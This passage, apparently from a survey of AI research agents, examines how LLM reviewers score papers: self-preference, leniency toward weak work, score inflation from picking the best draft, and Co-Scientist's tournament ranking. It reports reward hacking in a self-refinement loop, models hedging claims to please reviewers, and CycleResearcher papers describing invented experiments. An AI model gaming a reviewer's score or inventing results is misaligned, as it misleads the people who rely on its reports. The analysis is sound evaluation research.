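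The judges also gave their own family's answers more support than the other judges did. Awuni and colleagues define support as the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 49.7% and 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points for both. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly have measured quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. It would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and slightly below zero for Yi. Comparing judges on the same family's answers works because each comparison has one point of support to share out, so no judge can be more lenient overall than another.

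The average lift over all four families was 6.7 points, and it remained after controlling for human judgements on 248 of the pairs. When the researchers added the probability of the text to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They describe this as an association, not proof that familiarity causes the preference. A measure of overall stylistic similarity had no predictive value, but it may be too coarse to detect habits such as using lists. The judges were also unreliable, picking a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two answers changed.

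*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own wording from the test and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 30 rounds, each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points above the others and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 above, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 below.

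After controls for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, self-preference averaged 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but the average was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. The effect varied widely between judges in that model, so some may favour their own selections while others do the opposite.

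In a second experiment, the prompt called each selection either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average, regardless of which model had made them. A reviewer agent in a fresh session should therefore not be told that it wrote the paper. Story elements are very different from research papers, and removing the wording also removes the familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured. The experiment is good evidence that these models don't generally favour their own choices, but a model could still favour its own prose.

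### Leniency towards weak papers

In real peer review, leniency explained an apparent preference for machine style. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and classed texts above 15% as LLM-assisted. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, human papers averaged 5.12 from human reviewers and 5.37 from LLM-assisted ones, a difference of 0.25 points. LLM-assisted papers averaged 4.15 and 4.78 respectively, a difference of 0.63.

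The extra 0.38 points, an apparent sign of favouritism, disappeared when Sharma and colleagues controlled for the quality of the papers. LLM-assisted reviews were kinder to weak papers in general, and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. In the table above, leniency raises a whole row of scores equally, but leniency that falls mostly on weak work can look like a preference for whoever wrote it. *LLM-REVal* (2025), by contrast, reports that LLM reviewers accepted LLM-written papers more often than human-written ones.

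Other tests also found that models are more lenient towards weaker papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers and agreed better with people on stronger ones. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. When the models read only the text, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, so the models scored the worst papers more than 3.5 points above the human average.

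### ResearchArena's reviewers and authors

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report how three off-the-shelf coding agents scored their own and each other's research papers. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Moonshot AI's K2.5. In ResearchArena, a light framework built for the study, each agent received a computer-science topic and brief guidelines, then devised an idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers. All three then scored every paper from 0 to 10, and could inspect the code and logs as well as the manuscript.

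| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.95 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.69 |

Kimi Code, the most lenient reviewer, scored papers 2.8 points higher on average than Codex, the strictest. Whichever agent wrote the papers, Codex scored them lowest and Kimi Code scored them highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness outweigh any self-favouring, and they note that Kimi Code did not give its highest scores to its own papers.

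The conclusion about severity holds, but the point about Kimi Code is weak evidence against self-preference because it compares scores within one reviewer's row, the same calculation that was misleading for Qwen and Yi. All three reviewers ranked Kimi Code's papers last, so Kimi Code could score them too generously and still rank them last. A fairer test compares the three cells where an agent reviewed itself, which average 4.5, with the six where it reviewed another agent, which average just under 4.0. Differences in severity and paper quality cancel out in this comparison, leaving a self-preference of about half a point, less than a fifth of the gap in severity.

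Most of the half point comes from Codex. The other two reviewers scored Claude Code's papers 0.5 to 0.6 points above Codex's, but Codex scored its own a full point above Claude Code's. This may not be favouritism, because Codex's papers had the fewest mismatches with their own result files, and a reviewer that gives heavy weight to such mismatches would rank them first whoever wrote them. Zhang and colleagues did not report a significance test for the half point.

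### Scores after self-revision

Each agent also reviewed and scored its own output at the idea, experiment and paper stages, and revised it if the score fell below a threshold, for up to three rounds. The table gives the average change in score per round, with the share of rounds that raised the score in brackets.

| Agent | Idea | Experiment | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 (100%) | +2.2 (88%) | 0.0 (43%) |
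| Codex | +0.4 (35%) | +2.0 (78%) | +1.5 (64%) |
| Kimi Code | +3.0 (100%) | +2.2 (91%) | +1.6 (61%) |

Zhang and colleagues say that self-refinement works for ideas and experiments, but that revising a paper tends to leave its score unchanged or lower it. Their figures support this only for Claude Code, which lowered its paper's score in 23% of rounds. Codex and Kimi Code raised their scores in more than 60% of paper rounds, and Codex gained much less from revising ideas than from revising papers.

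These are the agents' own scores, so a rise doesn't show that the work improved. An agent revises only after a low score, so some of the rise would probably appear without any improvement, as with the weakest answers in HeurekaBench. Kimi Code had the largest gains at the idea stage, but its finished papers came last with every reviewer. Its ideas may still have improved, since a good idea can lead to a bad paper if the experiments go wrong.

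### What one reviewer's score carries

If each ResearchArena agent reported only its own score for its own papers, Kimi Code would report 5.0, Claude Code 4.6 and Codex 3.9. Kimi Code would have the highest score, even though all three reviewers rated its papers the weakest. Subtracting half a point from each score to correct for self-preference would not change the order, because the order comes from differences in how severely the reviewers grade.

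A reviewer's severity also affects which papers pass a fixed threshold. Claude Code's papers average 6.2 when Kimi Code reviews them, just above the default pass mark of 6 in ARIS, but 4.6 when Claude Code reviews them itself and 2.9 when Codex does. If a developer replaced Claude Code's self-review with Codex, the 1.7-point drop alone would not show self-preference, because Codex also scored Kimi Code's papers 1.3 points lower than Claude Code did, and neither of them wrote those. Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they detected.

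This kind of bias affects the choice among drafts less than it affects whether a draft passes a threshold. If one model writes all the drafts and one reviewer scores them, uniform leniency and self-preference add the same amount to every score, so the ranking stays the same. Leniency towards weak papers does more harm because it narrows the gaps between scores, so random variation has more influence on which draft wins. If reviewers prefer probable text, a same-model reviewer might also favour the draft most typical of the model, though Awuni and colleagues compared families of models, not drafts from a single model.

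A developer could measure a reviewer's leniency by having it score papers that people have already judged. The set should include weak papers as well as strong ones, because a single correction for all papers would be too small for the weak ones. Detecting self-preference also requires human-scored papers by both the research agent and other models. Averaging several reviewers' scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on any one reviewer but does not remove their average leniency.

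## Revising and selecting papers by the internal reviewer's score

Many research systems use the internal score to guide revision as well as to grade the result. In some, such as ARIS, the research agent revises a draft using the reviewer's score and list of weaknesses, then resubmits it until the score reaches a threshold or the system reaches its limit on rounds. Others run a fixed number of rounds and keep the version with the highest score.

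The same reviewer therefore sets the target and measures success. If it overrates papers with many ablation tables, the research agent will add them and the score will rise. Ding and colleagues found that only one of the nine closed-loop systems in their survey had an externally validated check within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### Why the winning draft scores too high

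Selecting drafts by score inflates the winner's score even when the reviewer has no self-preference and is right on average about every draft. Suppose a system writes 20 drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each review adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.87 × 1.12 ≈ 2.1 points above the average draft.

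Only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from quality (0.25 out of 1.25), so on average a fifth of the winner's lead over the average draft, about 0.4 points, reflects better quality. If the average draft deserves a 5, the system reports a score of 7.1 for a paper that deserves 5.4.

Selection still helps, because the winner is on average 0.4 points better than a draft picked at random. But writing more drafts raises the winner's score much faster than its quality. With 100 drafts, the winner's score is about 2.8 points above average and its quality about 0.56 points above average.

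Stopping once the score reaches a threshold has a similar effect. Suppose a paper deserves a 5, the threshold is 6, and the reviewer scores it up to four times while the text stays the same. Each review has a 16% chance of reaching 6, so the paper has about a 50% chance of passing. ARIS uses the same threshold and number of rounds by default, but it also requires every critical complaint to be resolved, which should make passing by chance less likely.

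### Errors that return with every review

Averaging several reviews of each draft reduces random errors but not the ones that the model repeats each time. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of true quality, $\sigma_p^2$ the variance of errors that repeat whenever the same model reviews the same draft, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of errors that change with each review. The average of $k$ reviews has variance

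$$v = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

The highest-scoring of 20 drafts has a score $1.87\sqrt{v}$ above average and a true quality $1.87\,\sigma_q^2/\sqrt{v}$ above average. The table uses the example's numbers, first with purely random errors and then with half of the error variance repeating.

| Reviews averaged per draft | Random errors: winner's score | Random errors: true quality | Half repeats: winner's score | Half repeats: true quality |
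|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.09 | +0.42 | +2.09 | +0.42 |
| 5 | +1.25 | +0.70 | +1.72 | +0.51 |
| Unlimited | +0.93 | +0.93 | +1.62 | +0.54 |

If the reviewer's errors were random, enough reviews would identify the best draft and score it correctly. But when half of the error variance repeats from one review to the next, the selected draft's score stays more than a point too high, however many reviews are run.

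A second review by the same model can also mislead, because the model repeats its errors. If the system picks the winner from one review per draft and the same model reviews it again in a fresh session, the winner will still score about 1.25 points above average. A reviewer with unrelated errors would score it only about 0.4 points above average. Developers could estimate the inflation by sending the winner and a few random drafts to a reviewer that had no part in the selection.

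### Resubmitting rejected papers

*LLM-REVal* simulates a conference where authors can resubmit, and reviewer agents decide which papers need revising. The simulation includes 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 papers that a research agent wrote from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 proposes the ideas and also reviews the papers, while DeepSeek-V3 writes and revises them. The research agent predicts its experimental results instead of running experiments. Each paper gets three reviews, a simulated rebuttal, three updated reviews and a meta-review, and passes if the seven scores average at least 6.

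In the first round, 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human papers passed. DeepSeek-V3 then revised the 22 rejected model-written papers and the 35 rejected human papers whose source files were available. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human papers.

These papers were chosen for revision because they scored low, so some of the gain would probably have appeared without revision, as with ResearchArena's self-revised drafts. Resubmitting some papers unchanged would have shown how much, but *LLM-REVal* reports no such control. It does report scores from three other models, which had not picked the papers. The original and revised averages for DeepSeek-R1 match those of the 22 model-written papers.

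| Reviewer | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, which had rejected the papers | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Scores from the other three models rose by about 0.10 on average, a third of the gain in DeepSeek-R1's scores. These models also scored the original papers above the pass mark of 6. On a sample of three topics, GPT-4o and Gemini gave model-written papers average scores of 6.17 and 6.21, compared with 6.17 from DeepSeek-R1, so they were hardly more lenient than DeepSeek-R1 in general. These results are consistent with much of the gain coming from the selection of papers with low scores, though the revisions may have helped a little.

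All the model-written papers had passed by the third round, but 5% of the human papers had not passed after five revisions. For the papers followed through all five revisions, average scores stayed between 5.3 and 5.8 for all four reviewer models. *LLM-REVal* attributes this to the models' dislike of critical topics such as bias and risk. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts tended to get lower scores.

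If that is right, it would be a systematic error that more reviews cannot remove, but the evidence is thin. Human reviewers at ICLR gave the papers that never passed about 5 out of 10, no higher than the models' scores. The best evidence that the models undervalued some of these papers is that ICLR accepted one of them.

Two of the study's co-authors also checked whether the revisions of the 22 model-written papers had fixed anything. They compared the relevant paragraphs in the two versions and counted a complaint as improved only if they both agreed. After excluding 56 complaints that rewriting could not resolve, such as requests for new baselines, they judged 81 of 174 improved, or 47%. (The paper's separate counts of complaints add up to 194 after the exclusion, which would make the share 42%.) The co-authors knew which version was the revision. The research agent had never run the experiments,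 so the improvements could not include new evidence.

### Keeping the best revision

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested a revision loop that started from 25 rejected and 5 borderline-accepted ICLR papers with public code. Over five rounds, the research agent edits the code, runs experiments and rewrites the manuscript, so it can change the evidence as well as the text. It sees its earlier drafts, the reviewer's complaints and its last score, while the reviewer sees only the current manuscript and any literature it finds. The paper doesn't name the research agent's base model, so it's unclear whether this is same-model or cross-model review.

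The main version of the experiment used the conference's human reviews to guide the first revision and the AI reviewer to guide the rest. On average, the AI reviewer gave the original papers 5.37 and the best revision of each paper 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. All 30 of the best revisions scored at least 6, compared with 12 of the originals.

The best-revision measure compares one score for each original with the highest of five scores for its revisions. Vats and colleagues list the round-by-round scores of ten randomly chosen papers, which allow a fairer comparison. The originals average 5.3, all revisions 5.5, the final revisions 5.8 and the best revisions 6.6. The papers therefore gained 0.5 points by the last round, less than half the 1.3-point gain measured with the best revisions.

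The five scores for a single paper vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The highest of five random draws with that spread would lie about 1.25 points above their mean, and the best revisions here lie 1.1 above. Chance alone could therefore explain why the best revisions scored higher than the typical ones. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, since the drafts did differ, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate those differences from noise in the reviews.

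Stanford Reviewer, a public reviewing agent outside the loop, also scored the best revisions higher than the originals, at 6.15 against 5.50. This is good evidence that the improvement was not peculiar to the system's own reviewer. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether "best" means the revision that the internal reviewer scored highest or the one that Stanford Reviewer scored highest. If it means the latter, selection could account for part of the gain.

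In the experiment's control, the research agent received the same fixed request for self-review in every round. Its papers improved less than those of the agent that received fresh reviews, according to the internal reviewer's average score in each round. This comparison doesn't depend on picking the best revision, so it is better evidence that the feedback helped. However, the internal reviewer was scoring revisions made in response to its own complaints, and Stanford Reviewer did not score the control. The paper reports no human judgement of the revisions.

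Revision resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. This is partly because the agent is instructed to keep the paper's central contribution and to record as unresolved any objection that would require replacing it. The remaining objections seem mostly sound. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 that cited earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the reviewer's point. In a separate sample of 500 rejected papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed 48% of rejections to execution alone, so this kind of revision could address at most about half of them.

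### Internal scores and human readers

The clearest comparison of a same-model loop with human judgement uses essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both revise and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately. Three people scored each version with the judge's rubric, and no one saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

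With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but less so, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

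Pan and colleagues also had a copy of the judge score each version without seeing the conversation. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human ones, even though the weights were the same. The gap between judge and human scores was also no longer significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation. A fresh session barely improved error-finding in Song's experiment, but it may be more useful for the final score. This evidence comes from old models and short essays, and Pan and colleagues did not test an author and judge on different models.

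### Claims that shrink under review

A draft can also score higher because it claims less. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight GPT versions and four models from other developers to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT. They counted ungrounded qualifications, which limit or question a claim without support in the material the model received.

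Requests to polish a paragraph left the number of ungrounded qualifications close to that in the original. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would "hold up under peer review", GPT-6-astra wrote 0.94 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Asking it to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much weaker one. Asking only for scientific accuracy produced about 80% as many qualifications as asking it to prepare for peer review, so a prompt can cause the increase without mentioning a reviewer.

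In another experiment, each model reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to address its own review, for three rounds. The models could not add results. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3%, GPT-6-astra 25.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1.2%. One revision changed the claim that a network "has better stability properties" to a statement that the authors "do not claim" this. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When models only polished the text over repeated rounds, they retracted almost nothing.

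Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers, and both classed 18 changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also examined 60 ungrounded qualifications from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A revision loop could therefore correct overclaiming while also adding redundant qualifications.

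AI reviewers rewarded both kinds of change. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns 0.69 to 1.29 points higher on a 10-point scale than polished versions by the same model. Deleting only the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 points. The deletions shortened the text by about a fifth, and scores fell further when more words were cut, so part of the drop may reflect lost content. These results may also help explain the score gains that Baumann and colleagues found when a model rewrote papers without doing new experiments.

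Four PhD students read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs and found the reviewer-oriented ones harder to read than the polished ones (5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75). They also found the authors less certain in the reviewer-oriented versions (3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4). The AI reviewers, however, had scored the same model's reviewer-oriented versions higher for clarity. Four readers are too few to settle the question, but the disagreement is reason enough to have people check a revision loop's output.

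### Training on the reviewer's score

A reviewer's score can also be used to train the writer model, which then learns the reviewer's preferences. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to supply the reward. They built CycleReviewer by fine-tuning Mistral-Large-2 on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. The largest of their three writer models also started from Mistral-Large-2, so it and CycleReviewer shared a base model.

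The prompts are the reference lists of 4,152 machine-learning papers. For each list $x$, the writer produces three papers, and CycleReviewer scores each one by simulating several reviewers and averaging their scores. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred example $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example $y_l$. Training then reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

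where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the writer assigns to paper $y$, $|y|$ is the paper's length in tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the scale and the required margin. A lower loss means the writer finds the preferred paper more probable, per token, relative to the rejected one. An additional term rewards the writer for giving the preferred paper a high probability. The updated writer then produces new papers for the next round.

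With the noise in the earlier example, the top-scored of three papers would actually be better than the bottom-scored one about 72% of the time. Random errors matter less in this training than in a single choice of draft, because they should largely cancel over thousands of pairs. But a consistent bias in CycleReviewer's scores, such as favoring confident introductions, does not cancel, so the writer learns it.

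To save time, the writer also invented the experimental results in its papers. The reward therefore depends only on whether the account of an experiment convinces the reviewer, not on whether the experiment worked. Weng and colleagues disclose this and warn readers that they do not advocate using language models to write papers.

CycleReviewer's reported mean absolute error in predicting paper scores was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers. This measure can favour a reviewer whose scores stay near the middle, because individual people's scores vary widely. In simulated peer review, the generated papers averaged 5.36, and 31.07% of them were accepted. Human preprints averaged 5.24 and accepted papers 5.69. Training was designed to raise this kind of score, and the generated papers describe experiments that nobody ran.

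## Ranking hypotheses by tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, Google's system for proposing research hypotheses, relies less on absolute scores than the revision loops do. Its Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the method chess federations use to rank players. If the agent is lenient toward all hypotheses, this does no harm to the ranking, because every match has one winner and one loser. But the agents that write, review and rank the hypotheses all run on Gemini, so they can still share errors.

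### Six agents on one base model

In Gottweis and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* study, the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 models, apart from some tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system turns it into a list of preferences and constraints. A Supervisor agent then assigns tasks to six specialised agents.

| Agent | What it receives | What it produces |
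|---|---|---|
| Generation | The goal, articles from web searches, existing hypotheses and feedback from the Meta-review agent | New hypotheses with proposed experiments |
| Reflection | One hypothesis, relevant articles and recurring problems from earlier reviews and matches | Reviews with criticisms and scores |
| Ranking | Two hypotheses and a review of each | A winner and new Elo ratings for both |
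| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | New hypotheses that combine, simplify or extend them |
| Proximity | All the hypotheses | A map of which ones are similar, for choosing matches and removing duplicates |
| Meta-review | All the reviews and debate transcripts | A summary of common criticisms for the other agents, and a final overview for the scientist |

The Evolution agent adds each revision of a hypothesis to the tournament as a new competitor, so a bad revision leaves the original intact, unlike in Xiang and colleagues' code-review experiment.

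The system adds the Meta-review agent's summary to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a proposed ALS drug that may not pass from the blood into the brain. If this problem appears in 90% of the reviews, the summary includes an instruction for the Reflection agent to check for it every time. This feedback makes the model's reviews more alike, so a mistaken objection would also spread if most reviews made it.

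### How the Reflection agent reviews a hypothesis

The Reflection agent first reviews hypotheses quickly, without tools, and discards those with obvious flaws. It gives the rest a full review, in which it searches the web for relevant articles and judges correctness, quality and novelty. In a deep verification review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and checks each one separately, without the surrounding argument. This resembles, on a small scale, a review in a fresh session.

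In an observation review, the agent also checks whether the hypothesis would explain existing experimental findings better than current theories do. In a simulation review, it works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to find where it could fail. Gottweis and colleagues say this assumes Gemini has an internal model of science good enough to predict what would happen. In a recurrent review, the agent adapts its full review to problems that keep coming up in the tournament.

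Web search made the biggest difference to judgements of novelty. Gottweis and colleagues took 200 research ideas from bioRxiv preprints posted after Gemini's training data ended. Because these ideas were already published, a good reviewer should have rated them unoriginal. The Reflection agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The paper's main text credits search with preventing hypotheses that seem new but are implausible. That claim is broader than the test supports, because the test measured whether the reviewer recognised published ideas and included no implausible ones.

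The reviewer's correctness score for the same ideas rose from 7.4 to 8.46 with search. Gottweis and colleagues treated every idea in the set as correct, so a reviewer that had only become more lenient would also have appeared to improve. The search could also return the preprint itself.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether review scores separate correct ideas from incorrect ones, using AUC, here the probability that a correct idea outscores an incorrect one. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the AUC was 0.643 without search and 0.651 with it. In a second test, the system had to rediscover the hypotheses of recent preprints while a filter kept the answers out of its search results. The full review had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance, and the recurrent review raised this to 0.597. On GPQA, the recurrent review made almost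 no difference (0.634 against 0.629).

These AUCs may understate the reviewer's ability, because recurrent reviews go to promising ideas, which are harder to tell apart than a random mixture. But the tournament depends most on telling promising ideas apart. The results also suggest that search helps a same-model reviewer mainly when it lacks a fact it can look up, such as whether someone has already published the idea.

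### How a debate decides a match

The Ranking agent compares two highly rated hypotheses by prompting Gemini to simulate a debate among a panel of experts who have no prior preference and can choose only one. The prompt includes the goal, the criteria, both hypotheses and a review of each. The debate usually lasts three to five turns, with a maximum of ten, and ends with the number identifying the better hypothesis. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison, with an instruction to ignore any scores in the reviews because they may not be comparable.

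One model plays all the experts in the debate. Its prompt includes the Reflection agent's reviews, along with any mistaken criticisms in them. If the reviewer missed a flaw, the model has to find it without help during the debate.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the debate prompt against a simple comparison, using pairs in which one answer was correct. Over 2,000 matches with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two prompts were about equally accurate, while with Gemini 2.5 Flash the debate was better. The debate was also better with both models on 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas. The simple prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate almost eliminated this bias. These are good reasons to use debates, but Gemini judged every test, so the results can't show whether a model from another developer would have chosen different winners.

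### Ratings and a worked match

In the standard Elo system, the expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their current ratings. After the match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The constant $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose a new hypothesis, A, plays hypothesis B, which is rated 1400, and take $K = 32$ for illustration. A's chance of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{0.5}) \approx 0.24$. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 24 points and moves to 1224, while B falls to 1376. If A loses, it drops about 8 points to 1192, and B rises to 1408. An upset therefore moves the ratings about three times as far as a win by the higher-rated hypothesis.

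The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. Twenty strong hypotheses and twenty weak ones would both average 1200 in separate tournaments. A rating of 1400 means only that the judge tends to prefer a hypothesis to others in its pool.

The top rating can also rise when no hypothesis has improved. Suppose four copies of the same hypothesis enter a tournament with 1200 points each. After the first round, the two winners have 1216 points and the losers 1184. The winners then play each other, and one of them reaches 1232.

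### Later hypotheses beat earlier ones

Gottweis and colleagues examined hypothesis ratings for 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, that people had entered into Co-Scientist by early February 2025. For each goal, they divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system generated them, then recorded each group's highest rating and the average of its top ten ratings. Both measures rose steadily from the earliest group to the latest.

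This comparison is better than tracking a single top rating over time, since early and late hypotheses compete in the same pool. It is good evidence that Gemini judges the later ones to be better. But the Evolution agent builds later hypotheses from earlier winners, and the Generation agent's prompt includes a summary of past criticisms. The later hypotheses may therefore be better science, or may only be closer to what Gemini favours when judging. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system does not directly optimise the rating, though their supplement also calls it a key metric that guides the system's feedback loops. Choosing the top hypothesis from a noisy ranking also tends to overstate its quality, as it does with internal scores.

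The Co-Scientist paper found no sign that the ratings had stopped rising and suggests that more computing time could bring further gains. This evidence only supports gains in the ratings, which are based on the Ranking agent's judgments.

### Ratings against known answers

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against an external benchmark by giving Co-Scientist GPQA questions as research goals. They sorted its answers into bands of 50 rating points, and the share of correct answers generally rose with the rating. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

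Ratings for different questions come from different pools, so a high rating band could fill up with answers to easy questions. For reference, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times and compared its accuracy on the same mix of questions. They also checked that higher-ranked answers to the same question were correct more often.

This is the best evidence that the tournament can identify a correct answer. However, experts already know the answers to GPQA questions, and much of that knowledge is probably in Gemini's training data. A new hypothesis may depend on facts that nobody has established. The average can also hide topics on which Gemini is consistently wrong, and there a wrong answer should win its matches.

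The evidence for the Evolution agent is weaker. On 134 GPQA questions where a revised answer ranked first, that answer was correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrevised answer. The confidence interval for the 4.5-point gain runs from −2 to 11, so the data are consistent with no gain. On the preprint task, the average quality of the best idea rose from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, a gain of 0.9 (interval 0.05 to 1.7), but the scoring was automatic.

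### Fifteen goals from experts

Seven biomedical experts then set 15 difficult research goals and supplied their own best guess for each. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses into a tournament with hypotheses from Co-Scientist and from five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1. Given enough computing time, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were rated highest. The experts' guesses rose in rating as Co-Scientist revised them, and eventually overtook the system's own hypotheses.

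Co-Scientist's own judge produced these ratings. The same Gemini agents had selected and revised Co-Scientist's hypotheses over many rounds, while the competing models and the experts had not tailored their answers to that judge. Even so, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 were competitive and used far less computing time.

In a separate comparison on the same 15 goals, four other judge models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, ranked the output of Co-Scientist, o1 and two Gemini models. All four ranked Co-Scientist first on average. A bias toward Gemini's prose would not easily explain the OpenAI judges' rankings, and it would also have favored the two plain Gemini models. But a bias common to all language models, perhaps toward long and detailed proposals, could explain the result.

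### When two judges disagree

Judge models from different developers don't always agree on the ranking. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, compared four systems that generate research ideas, including their own, InsightAgents, and AI Scientist-v2. Each system wrote proposals on 100 topics in natural-language processing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 separately judged every pair of proposals, in both orders, on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and the researchers converted each model's verdicts into Elo ratings.

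Both judges ranked InsightAgents first on novelty, significance and effectiveness, and AI Scientist-v2 first on feasibility. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked InsightAgents first, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked AI Scientist-v2 first and InsightAgents second. This split appeared whether InsightAgents retrieved papers online or used a prebuilt collection. All four systems had generated their text with GPT-5.6 Luna, so a bias toward GPT prose in the GPT judge would not have favoured any one system. The two judges seem to have applied different standards for clarity.

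The clarity gap may have been small. Two human researchers ranked the proposals on ten of the topics and rated the two systems about equally clear, with InsightAgents slightly ahead. People and each language-model judge disagreed over which proposal was better in no more than 10% of comparisons, and most other mismatches involved a tie. So Ma and colleagues have evidence that the judges agree on large differences. But candidates near the top of a tournament are often close in quality, and the choice of judge can then decide which one a scientist sees first. Co-Scientist's tournament can't reveal such a disagreement because one base model is the only judge.

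### Blind ratings by experts

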